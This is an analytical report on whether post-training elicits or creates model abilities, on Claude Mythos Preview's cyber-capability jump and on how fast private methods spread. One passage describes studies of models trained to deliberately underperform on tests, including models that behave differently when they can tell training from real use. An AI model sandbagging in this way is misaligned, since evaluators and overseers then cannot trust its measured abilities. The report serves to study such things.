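To test whether a model had an ability before further training, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k equals *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*, as with Greenblatt's programs.

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, so *p* is 0.001. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always see it fail. If reinforcement learning then raises *p* to 0.5, the model seems to have gained a new ability. But a tester who had allowed the base model 1,000 attempts, and could recognise a correct answer, would have had a 63% chance of finding one.

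Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve while raising its average single-attempt score. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. If training raises its chance on the first to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

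*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

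Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the usual training method helps explain this. This method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will include a success less than 2% of the time.

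*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one team's base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while its trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. It acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample, and that it had not tried the longer and more varied training that other researchers say can expand a model's abilities.

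If the base model does set the limit, these training runs fell well short of it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning methods, and with each one, the trained model's success rate in a single attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's with 256 attempts. Commercial developers train for much longer, so this gap is weak evidence of how much ability remains hidden in their products.

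Outsiders may not need to train a base model to get more out of it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) has a base model repeatedly rewrite parts of its answer, favouring text it assigns a high probability. This takes extra computation at run time, but the answers were nearly as good as those of a model given further training, on the kind of task used in that training, and sometimes better on other kinds. That is hard to explain unless the base model already had most of the ability.

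### Problems the base model could not solve

With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was sound. They used another model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its decisions by hand. By this count, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier tests, because the base model needed few attempts to solve the problems with sound reasoning, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

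Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Their check on the AIME covered only a handful of problems, so Wen and colleagues' result is better evidence for that exam. But luck can't easily explain why base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

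Other researchers looked for tasks where models had no rare successes for training to build on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used programming puzzles adapted from an old computer game about sorting robots, written in a notation that no model had seen. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so the researchers first gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the checks, then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped to nearly 100%, with almost no warning for anyone tracking only complete solutions.

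In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) watched a model build a new procedure. They trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. For example, one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, so *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*. During reinforcement learning, the model began going straight from *bae* to *a*. It discovered many such shortcuts and reused them on other problems. On the two hardest levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem before reinforcement learning, but could solve problems within 16 attempts afterward.

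The same researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter language model that had to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the harder circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After it, with 16 attempts, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest of the four harder levels and 4 of 40 at the hardest. It also used one kind of shortcut that the training had never required.

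However, these problems were hard because the researchers limited the length of the answer too tightly for the step-by-step solution to fit. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when it had room for every step. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of these problems too. In that case, part of the new ability would be a shorter way of doing something the model could already do.

### When training extends a model's reach

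Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the two sets of results are compatible. They trained small models on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. The models became more reliable on problems of the original length, but solved no more of them within 128 attempts than before. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised the share of longer problems they could solve by up to 42 percentage points. Practice on much longer problems was too hard to help in the same way.

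A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. Initial training data covers maths and programming well, so the models Yue and colleagues tested may have had little new to learn in those areas.

New abilities still seem to need some earlier material to build on. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to an unfamiliar type of story problem when simple examples of it had made up at least 1% of the initial training data, but not when they had made up 0.1%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for combining skills. A model fine-tuned on two-part problems learned to solve longer chains through reinforcement learning. A model that could do each part but had seen no examples of parts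 joined together did not improve.

A developer can also supply the missing material. Cai and colleagues looked for problems near the limit of what each of five models could solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned each model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models could not solve, but failed on about 38 that the base models had solved.

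It is hard to tell whether about 60 worked solutions taught each model something new or showed it how to use what it already knew. The case for new ability is stronger when a model learns from many solutions written by a more capable model, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

### Accessible support

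In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define elicitation and creation in a way that fits both sets of results. They define a model's accessible support as everything it can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation when it adds new behaviours to the set. The definitions have to refer to budgets because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so hardly anything it writes after training was strictly impossible before.

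In their account, a base model can already do some things reliably, such as following a simple format, and training only makes it more consistent. It does other things rarely, like solving a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training can make these common. Some abilities require a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary attempts almost never succeed. Training then needs an addition such as partial credit or a search that saves promising unfinished solutions. Finally, a task may require information that the model doesn't have.

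Sun and colleagues' puzzles seem to be behind the barrier, since the model learned to solve them only after it had received partial credit. Most of Yue and colleagues' results look like cases where training made rare successes common.

Making a rare success common can still look like a jump. Reinforcement learning often balances two aims, a higher reward and staying close to the original model. Li and Liu show what the ideal balance does to the odds of a right answer against a wrong one:

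*new odds = old odds × e^(reward advantage × strength)*

The strength of training is how heavily it weighs reward against staying close to the original model. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts, and a right answer earns one point more than a wrong one. After training, the model is right about 2% of the time at a strength of 3, 13% at 5, 52% at 7 and 89% at 9. Its score rises slowly at first and then quickly, although it could occasionally find the answer all along. Real training will not follow this curve exactly, but a developer that tests intermediate versions could see the score climb, while the public may see only the finished model.

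Testers could use the same idea before further training starts. If a base model occasionally completes a dangerous task over thousands of attempts, further training could probably make it do so reliably. Repeated failure is less reassuring, since Sun and colleagues' model went from no successes to nearly complete success. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is also within reach for a company that can afford that many attempts and check the results automatically, though not for almost anyone else.

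Some researchers object that reinforcement learning does create abilities, because a program can often check a solution that no person could have demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can contribute but give most of the credit to the search, tools or new information that developers combine with it. The disagreement is partly about words. Either way, if training had to build an ability, nobody could have gotten it from the earlier model with better prompts alone.

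### Lambert's elicitation theory

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks post-training is mostly elicitation. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares it to a Formula 1 season. Teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then adjust the aerodynamics and other systems for months, and the best teams gain far more from these adjustments than from the new chassis. His own team raised the average score of OLMoE, a small model, from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

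The main counterargument is that post-training teaches models specific skills. OpenMathInstruct 2 improved a model's maths by fine-tuning it on up to 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching new skills than drawing out existing ones. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early in that training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now achieve far better results. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to tell which skills are new, but he thinks drawing out existing ability is much more efficient for now.

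The small number of problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model makes many attempts at each one. Sun and colleagues used only 742 training puzzles, but at their standard settings of 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, the model made roughly 350,000 attempts during the 450 steps when it seemed to be making no progress. It could have learned a great deal from those attempts.

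On Lambert's theory, the gains need not run out soon, because he expects each larger base model to give post-training more to work with. The gains should also vary by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best post-trained models built using similar amounts of computation. The base models were close behind on tests that mainly require knowledge, but far behind in hard maths and following instructions. Post-training may therefore do more to help a model use what it knows than to uncover facts it seemed not to know.

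### How little training can be enough

A model with a hidden ability can get the same test score as a model without that ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes telling them apart by measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training data as it improves. A model that needs only a little information to improve probably had the ability already.

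*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models whose abilities had been deliberately locked, so the hidden ability was known to exist. On tasks requiring long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds.

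Poor demonstrations worked less well, and adding more did not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability if the researchers could at least recognise good answers and the model's first attempts were not too bad. If the hidden ability exceeded what any person could do, a tester might have neither good demonstrations nor a way to judge the answers.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 study, measured how many parameters of ordinary models must be trained to recover the gains from full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, often billions. Training 10 to 100 parameters, chosen at random, recovered up to half of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. A change that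 small can hardly contain a new skill, so it must mostly redirect what the model has already learned. But the study measured gains from fine-tuning, so its result may not apply to abilities that take extended reinforcement learning to build.

Very little training produced these large effects, as an overhang requires. Companies have already done much of this training on the models they sell, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on a few demonstrations that its developer never tried.

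A model that deliberately underperformed could make the gap large and hard to see, because its test results would look like a weaker model's. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes experiments on models that researchers trained to do this. Fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of the models' full performance, even when a much weaker model supervised the training. Recovery was much lower when the models could tell training from real use, falling from 88% to 36% on maths problems with the weakest supervisor.

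## Claude Mythos Preview: how much of the jump came from the model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

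It therefore gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. This programme, Project Glasswing, combined a new model with a large budget and an organised search, so if people found more flaws, it would be unclear which of these was responsible.

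### About seven months ahead

The estimate that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend comes from Epoch AI's index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, compared with 3 to 13 for Mythos Preview. Both intervals depend on the same uncertain trend line, so their overlap doesn't mean that the two models may be equally good.

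Most of these benchmarks test exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Few provide much evidence of how well a model finds flaws. Much of Mythos Preview's lead appeared on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic helped create SCONE-bench and ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's results on that benchmark. AISI's tests are independent.

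The index also mixes benchmarks that count only a model's first attempt with benchmarks that count a success in any of several attempts. So although Epoch AI's estimate is good evidence of a jump, it can't show by itself how much of the jump came from the model.

### Why early comparisons found almost no jump

A month after the announcement, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public results on hacking and reached a very different estimate. It put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. Even the top of its range for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months.

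Part of the disagreement arose because two versions of the model shared a name. Some early tests, including AISI's, used an early checkpoint, saved before Anthropic had finished the model. Glasswing's partners received a stronger version. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a practice network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one completed it in 6 of 10. The newer one also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so people who said it had matched Mythos Preview were right about the early checkpoint.

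The other problem was that several tests had become too easy. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this as its strongest evidence against a large jump. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger one particular flaw. AISI's short hacking tasks were also too easy to measure the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. It solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with AISI's small token budget. Harder benchmarks that came out after the announcement separated the models much better.

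Another objection in the sceptical analysis still has some force, which is that earlier models were dated from their public release but Mythos Preview was dated from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Dating it from public release would shorten its lead by a month for every month between the two dates. This matters more for judging what the public can buy than what AI companies can do.

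AISI's simulation also shows how a pass mark can exaggerate a jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. With the same token limit, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the early Mythos checkpoint completed 22. That is a clear improvement, but much less dramatic than going from no completed attacks to three. The last four steps still matter a great deal to an attacker who needs to control the whole network. Real networks would also be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

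### Exploiting flaws with the old set-up

Anthropic's own experiments come closer to isolating the model's effect. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which Opus 4.6 tried to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so a success did not mean that the attack could take over a real user's computer.

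Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, so it did not completely lack the ability. By Li and Liu's definition, this would be a rare ability that further training made common. But both successes may have involved unusually easy flaws, in which case more attempts would have helped little with the other flaws.

Newer benchmarks make that explanation look less likely to cover the whole gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested every model on ExploitBench's 41 flaws with the same scaffold and turn limit. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, on 21 flaws, while no other model did so on any. One other model did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold, so better scaffolding could add something, but far less than the new model did.

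On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. Both ran in Claude Code with identical prompts and a two-hour limit. Cheng and colleagues report that the totals rise to 226 and 36 when attacks that used some other flaw are included. By that count, Mythos Preview still succeeded about 6 times as often as Opus 4.6, down from about 10 times.

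These tests don't rule out a much better scaffold for Opus 4.6, but they show that Anthropic didn't need one to get the improvement. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that they came from the model's general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently.

### Did people find more because they searched more?

Finding flaws is harder to judge because no unsaturated public benchmark measures it well. Epoch AI instead counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with a great deal of new spending on looking for flaws.

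Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The search turned up a serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. Even an older model would probably find many flaws with that budget, especially in software that nobody had searched with AI before.

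There is direct evidence that older models could do this. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Claude had also found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in other well-tested software. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla later credited both Mythos Preview and other AI models with helping it fix an unprecedented number of flaws.

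The closest thing to a fair comparison is a test in which Anthropic's models try to crash open-source programs. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. That is a little more than double, but far smaller than the gap in exploitation. Someone with Opus 4.6 could have closed part of the gap in crashes by paying for more runs.

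### Eight small models and one known flaw

The start-up AISLE went further and argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small, cheap models a piece of code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised it, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a system that finds and fixes flaws with models from several developers. It also has relevant experience, having found more than 180 confirmed flaws.

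The test covered only the last part of the search, because AISLE had already picked out the right function and explained where its input came from. Fort acknowledges this, and argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. But the small models were much less reliable on a subtler flaw from the same announcement, and only one fully recovered the published analysis.

A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw after the code was fixed. AISLE responded by running six models three times each on both the flawed and fixed versions. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. Only one model was right in all six of its runs. This greatly weakens the original result, because a program that labeled all code unsafe would also have scored eight out of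 eight.

False alarms matter because most code is safe. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 10 of them with serious flaws, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the safe ones. Its users would have to check 6,670 warnings to find 10 flaws. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks more like flawed code than ordinary code does. Fort takes the need to check warnings as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, but a better model can do some of the checking itself. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview produces fewer false alarms partly because it can build a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real.

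Giving models a whole file instead of one function makes the task much harder. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. In AISLE's test, Kimi K2 had recognised the flaw every time, but had also flagged the repaired version every time. The rediscovery paper concludes that public evidence does not yet separate the model's ability from its scaffold and search budget, which still seems right for finding flaws.

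### The search that curl had already done

Sceptics often cite curl, a data transfer program that runs in billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), says that earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed security flaws. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl for him. The resulting report listed five security flaws, but Stenberg's team confirmed only one, which was of low severity.

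Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. He noted that the earlier tools had the advantage of going first, when there were more and easier flaws to find. Epoch AI went further and concluded that earlier models seemed to have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have.

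Later events make the stronger conclusion doubtful. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 more security flaws. The team rated one high-severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. By November, it had confirmed 81 flaws that year. Some may have been in new code, and newer models may have found others, so it isn't clear how many Mythos Preview could have found in May. But one scan by one person clearly hadn't established how many flaws there were to find. Stenberg had expected more flaws to be found, because researchers can keep finding new ways to prompt the models they already have.

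The November figures also show why raw counts can mislead. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed security flaws. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, though it had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a 2026 comparison of 24 model configurations in one scaffold, found from maintainers' feedback that models typically overstate severity. Anthropic's early results for Mythos Preview looked better, with its contractors agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic was paying those contractors, whereas maintainers have to handle the extra work that reports create.

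### What came from the model and what came from the search

The jump in exploitation is consistent with a better model. The scaffolds were simple or the same for every model, the gap was often tenfold or more, and the results on simulated networks provide independent support. Since Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation, most of the 7-month lead probably came from the model too. AISI's results also improved when it received a newer Mythos checkpoint, which further supports this explanation.

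By contrast, much of the rise in recorded flaws could be explained by people starting to fund and organise the use of an existing ability. Opus 4.6 was already finding serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, and curl had gone through hundreds of AI-assisted fixes before the Mythos scan. Mythos Preview seems to have made each search more productive and its results easier to trust, but how much that added is unknown. To find out, someone would have to give Opus 4.6 the same software and budget, and have people check its reports just as carefully.

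This supports Alfour on one point, since public models had a large amount of useful ability before most software projects used it. But it was hardly a secret, because Anthropic had published its Firefox results a month before Glasswing, and companies such as AISLE had been selling the same kind of search. The ability that did look new in April was the one the older model almost never showed in the published tests.

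## How long an unreleased method stays private

A new elicitation method can surprise the public only if few people know about it beforehand. When a company has released a product that depended on a private method, competitors have usually caught up within months. It is harder to find out how long the company had the method before it released anything.

### A technique with many discoverers

According to Christiano, several people independently discovered chain-of-thought, or step-by-step, prompting within two months of GPT-3's release in mid-2020. He therefore doubts that such inventions depend on any one person or paper. Similarly, he says that developers independently explored the ideas behind LangChain and AutoGPT, early software for building agents, several times, and that the tools caught on before they worked well.

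Still, a technique can stay obscure long after people discover it. Google researchers published the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, about a year and a half after those first discoveries, and Kojima and colleagues published another that May. Nobody was keeping the technique secret, but a safety tester in 2021 could easily have missed it.

Prompts are also the easiest methods to rediscover, because anyone with access to a model can try a new sentence for a few cents. Finding a new training method takes many experiments on expensive hardware, so far fewer people can do it.

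### Four months from o1 to an open equal

OpenAI's o1 depended on a more expensive method, reinforcement learning on long written reasoning. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q-Star, which some staff considered a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level maths problems. By July 2024, according to Reuters, the company was calling the project Strawberry. OpenAI announced o1 that September. If Q-Star was an early form of the same work, OpenAI had a promising version of the method at least ten months before customers could use a model trained with it.

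Open copies then arrived quickly:

| Date | Release | Weeks after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of R1 online | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model | 11 |
| 10 January 2025 | A Berkeley group releases Sky-T1, which cost under $450 to train | 17 |
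| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1's parameters and a paper on its training | 19 |
| 24 January 2025 | TinyZero, also from Berkeley, reproduces the effect on a number game for about $30 | 19 |
| 31 January 2025 | A team led from Stanford releases s1 | 20 |

DeepSeek's R1 was about level with o1 in maths. OpenAI had not published its method, but its announcement of o1 included charts in which accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

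The s1 team fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. To make the model think for longer, the team's software added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, and the model often went back and checked its work. The original model scored 27% on the 2024 AIME maths exam. The fine-tuned model scored 50%, or 57% with the extra thinking, compared with 45% for o1-preview and 74% for the full o1.

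The low cost covers only the last step. Alibaba had already paid to train the starting model, and Google had built a model that could write the worked solutions. Sky-T1 likewise learned from QwQ's answers. So once a few well-funded companies had reproduced the method, small groups could get much of the benefit for almost nothing.

About 14 months passed between the first report about Q-Star and the release of a downloadable model as good as o1. For the first ten months, OpenAI's customers had nothing comparable. This is a rough estimate, because the work may have changed a great deal after 2023.

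### Routes out of a company

Publishing a paper, as DeepSeek did, spreads a method fastest because everyone learns it at once. Companies now publish fewer of their best techniques, so the other ways a method spreads matter more.

Employees can move to a competitor, and they still remember what worked even if a contract stops them from taking files. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, left OpenAI for Meta in 2025. The basic method was already public by then, so his move is an example of how a method can spread between companies, but it doesn't show how quickly that can happen. Employees can take ideas with them more easily than data. Epoch AI thinks most progress in AI software might come from better training data, and nobody can memorize a huge, carefully prepared dataset.

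A released product can also reveal a method. R1 displayed its full reasoning, so anyone could see it plan, find mistakes and start again. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but a competitor can still train on the answers. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation. Distillation also lets a competitor acquire an ability without learning how the original developer produced it.

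Some unreleased methods become public through leaks. In spring 2026, the full source code of Claude Code became public, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #162*. The same week, outsiders learned of Mythos before Anthropic had announced it. Competitors could study Claude Code's scaffold line by line, but they could learn little from the news about Mythos about how to build such a model.

Several of these routes open only when a company releases a product, because competitors have to query a model to distil it and users have to try it to discover tricks. Before release, a method can get out only through papers, departing staff, leaks or someone else's research. A company that used a method only on its own projects could therefore probably keep it private for longer than OpenAI kept the method behind o1.

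### How far open models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed models after about three months on average. A year earlier, it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The two estimates used different measures, which may account for some of the drop.

A three-month lag would leave a company little time to exploit a secret after releasing a product. But the lag is counted from the closed model's release, so it excludes any months the company spent using the model internally. A company that kept a model to itself for six months before releasing it would have had a nine-month lead by the time an open model caught up.

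Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much in real use. A model trained on another model's answers to common questions could have the same weakness, so the lag on an unusual and dangerous task might be longer than average.

### The argument from Llama

In late 2024, participants in an online debate about AI progress used Meta's Llama 3 405B to argue that no company had much "secret sauce". Meta had published a detailed report on the model that July. It had trained the model with conservative methods and about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to what the leading companies used, and the model performed close to the level of their best models. The participants argued that if those companies had much better private methods, their models should have been far ahead.

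One participant applied the same reasoning to claims that published ideas could together make training 1,000 times more efficient. If that were true, a training run costing about $300,000 should have produced a model as good as Llama 3 405B, but no such model existed. Another participant accepted that the leading companies probably had no more than a twofold advantage over published algorithms. Jack Clark of Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese company Tencent. Its new model seemed to him to differ from Western ones mainly in how much computation had gone into it.

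The argument was strongest for the first large training run. Even then, the participant who made it acknowledged that training like o1's might help and that nobody outside knew how much. The argument also relied on comparing released models, which can't reveal a method that a company has not yet used in a product, such as the one OpenAI had a few months earlier.

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that make the role of computation look much smaller. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most 2.5 times as many as Llama 3 405B used, an increase far too small to explain the difference in ability.

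backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes post-training. A commenter thinks the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Kaplan also says computation remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas.

Improvements in algorithms can be shared across companies rather than kept secret. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the training computation needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that pace, shared progress in the more than two years since Llama 3 405B would have cut the computation needed by a factor of over 100. Showing that a company has a private lead therefore requires comparing companies at the same date.

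Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data. The Llama argument therefore no longer supports the view that computation explains most differences between models. The leading companies' methods may still be broadly similar, though outsiders can't verify this.

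### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence of a private lead comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated for 11 weeks. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own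 research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said they could give others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not have settled every question.

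According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores from recent internal models raised an estimate of the acceleration in AI progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The internal scores also made it much less plausible that progress had taken a single step with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, which outsiders could argue from public models alone.

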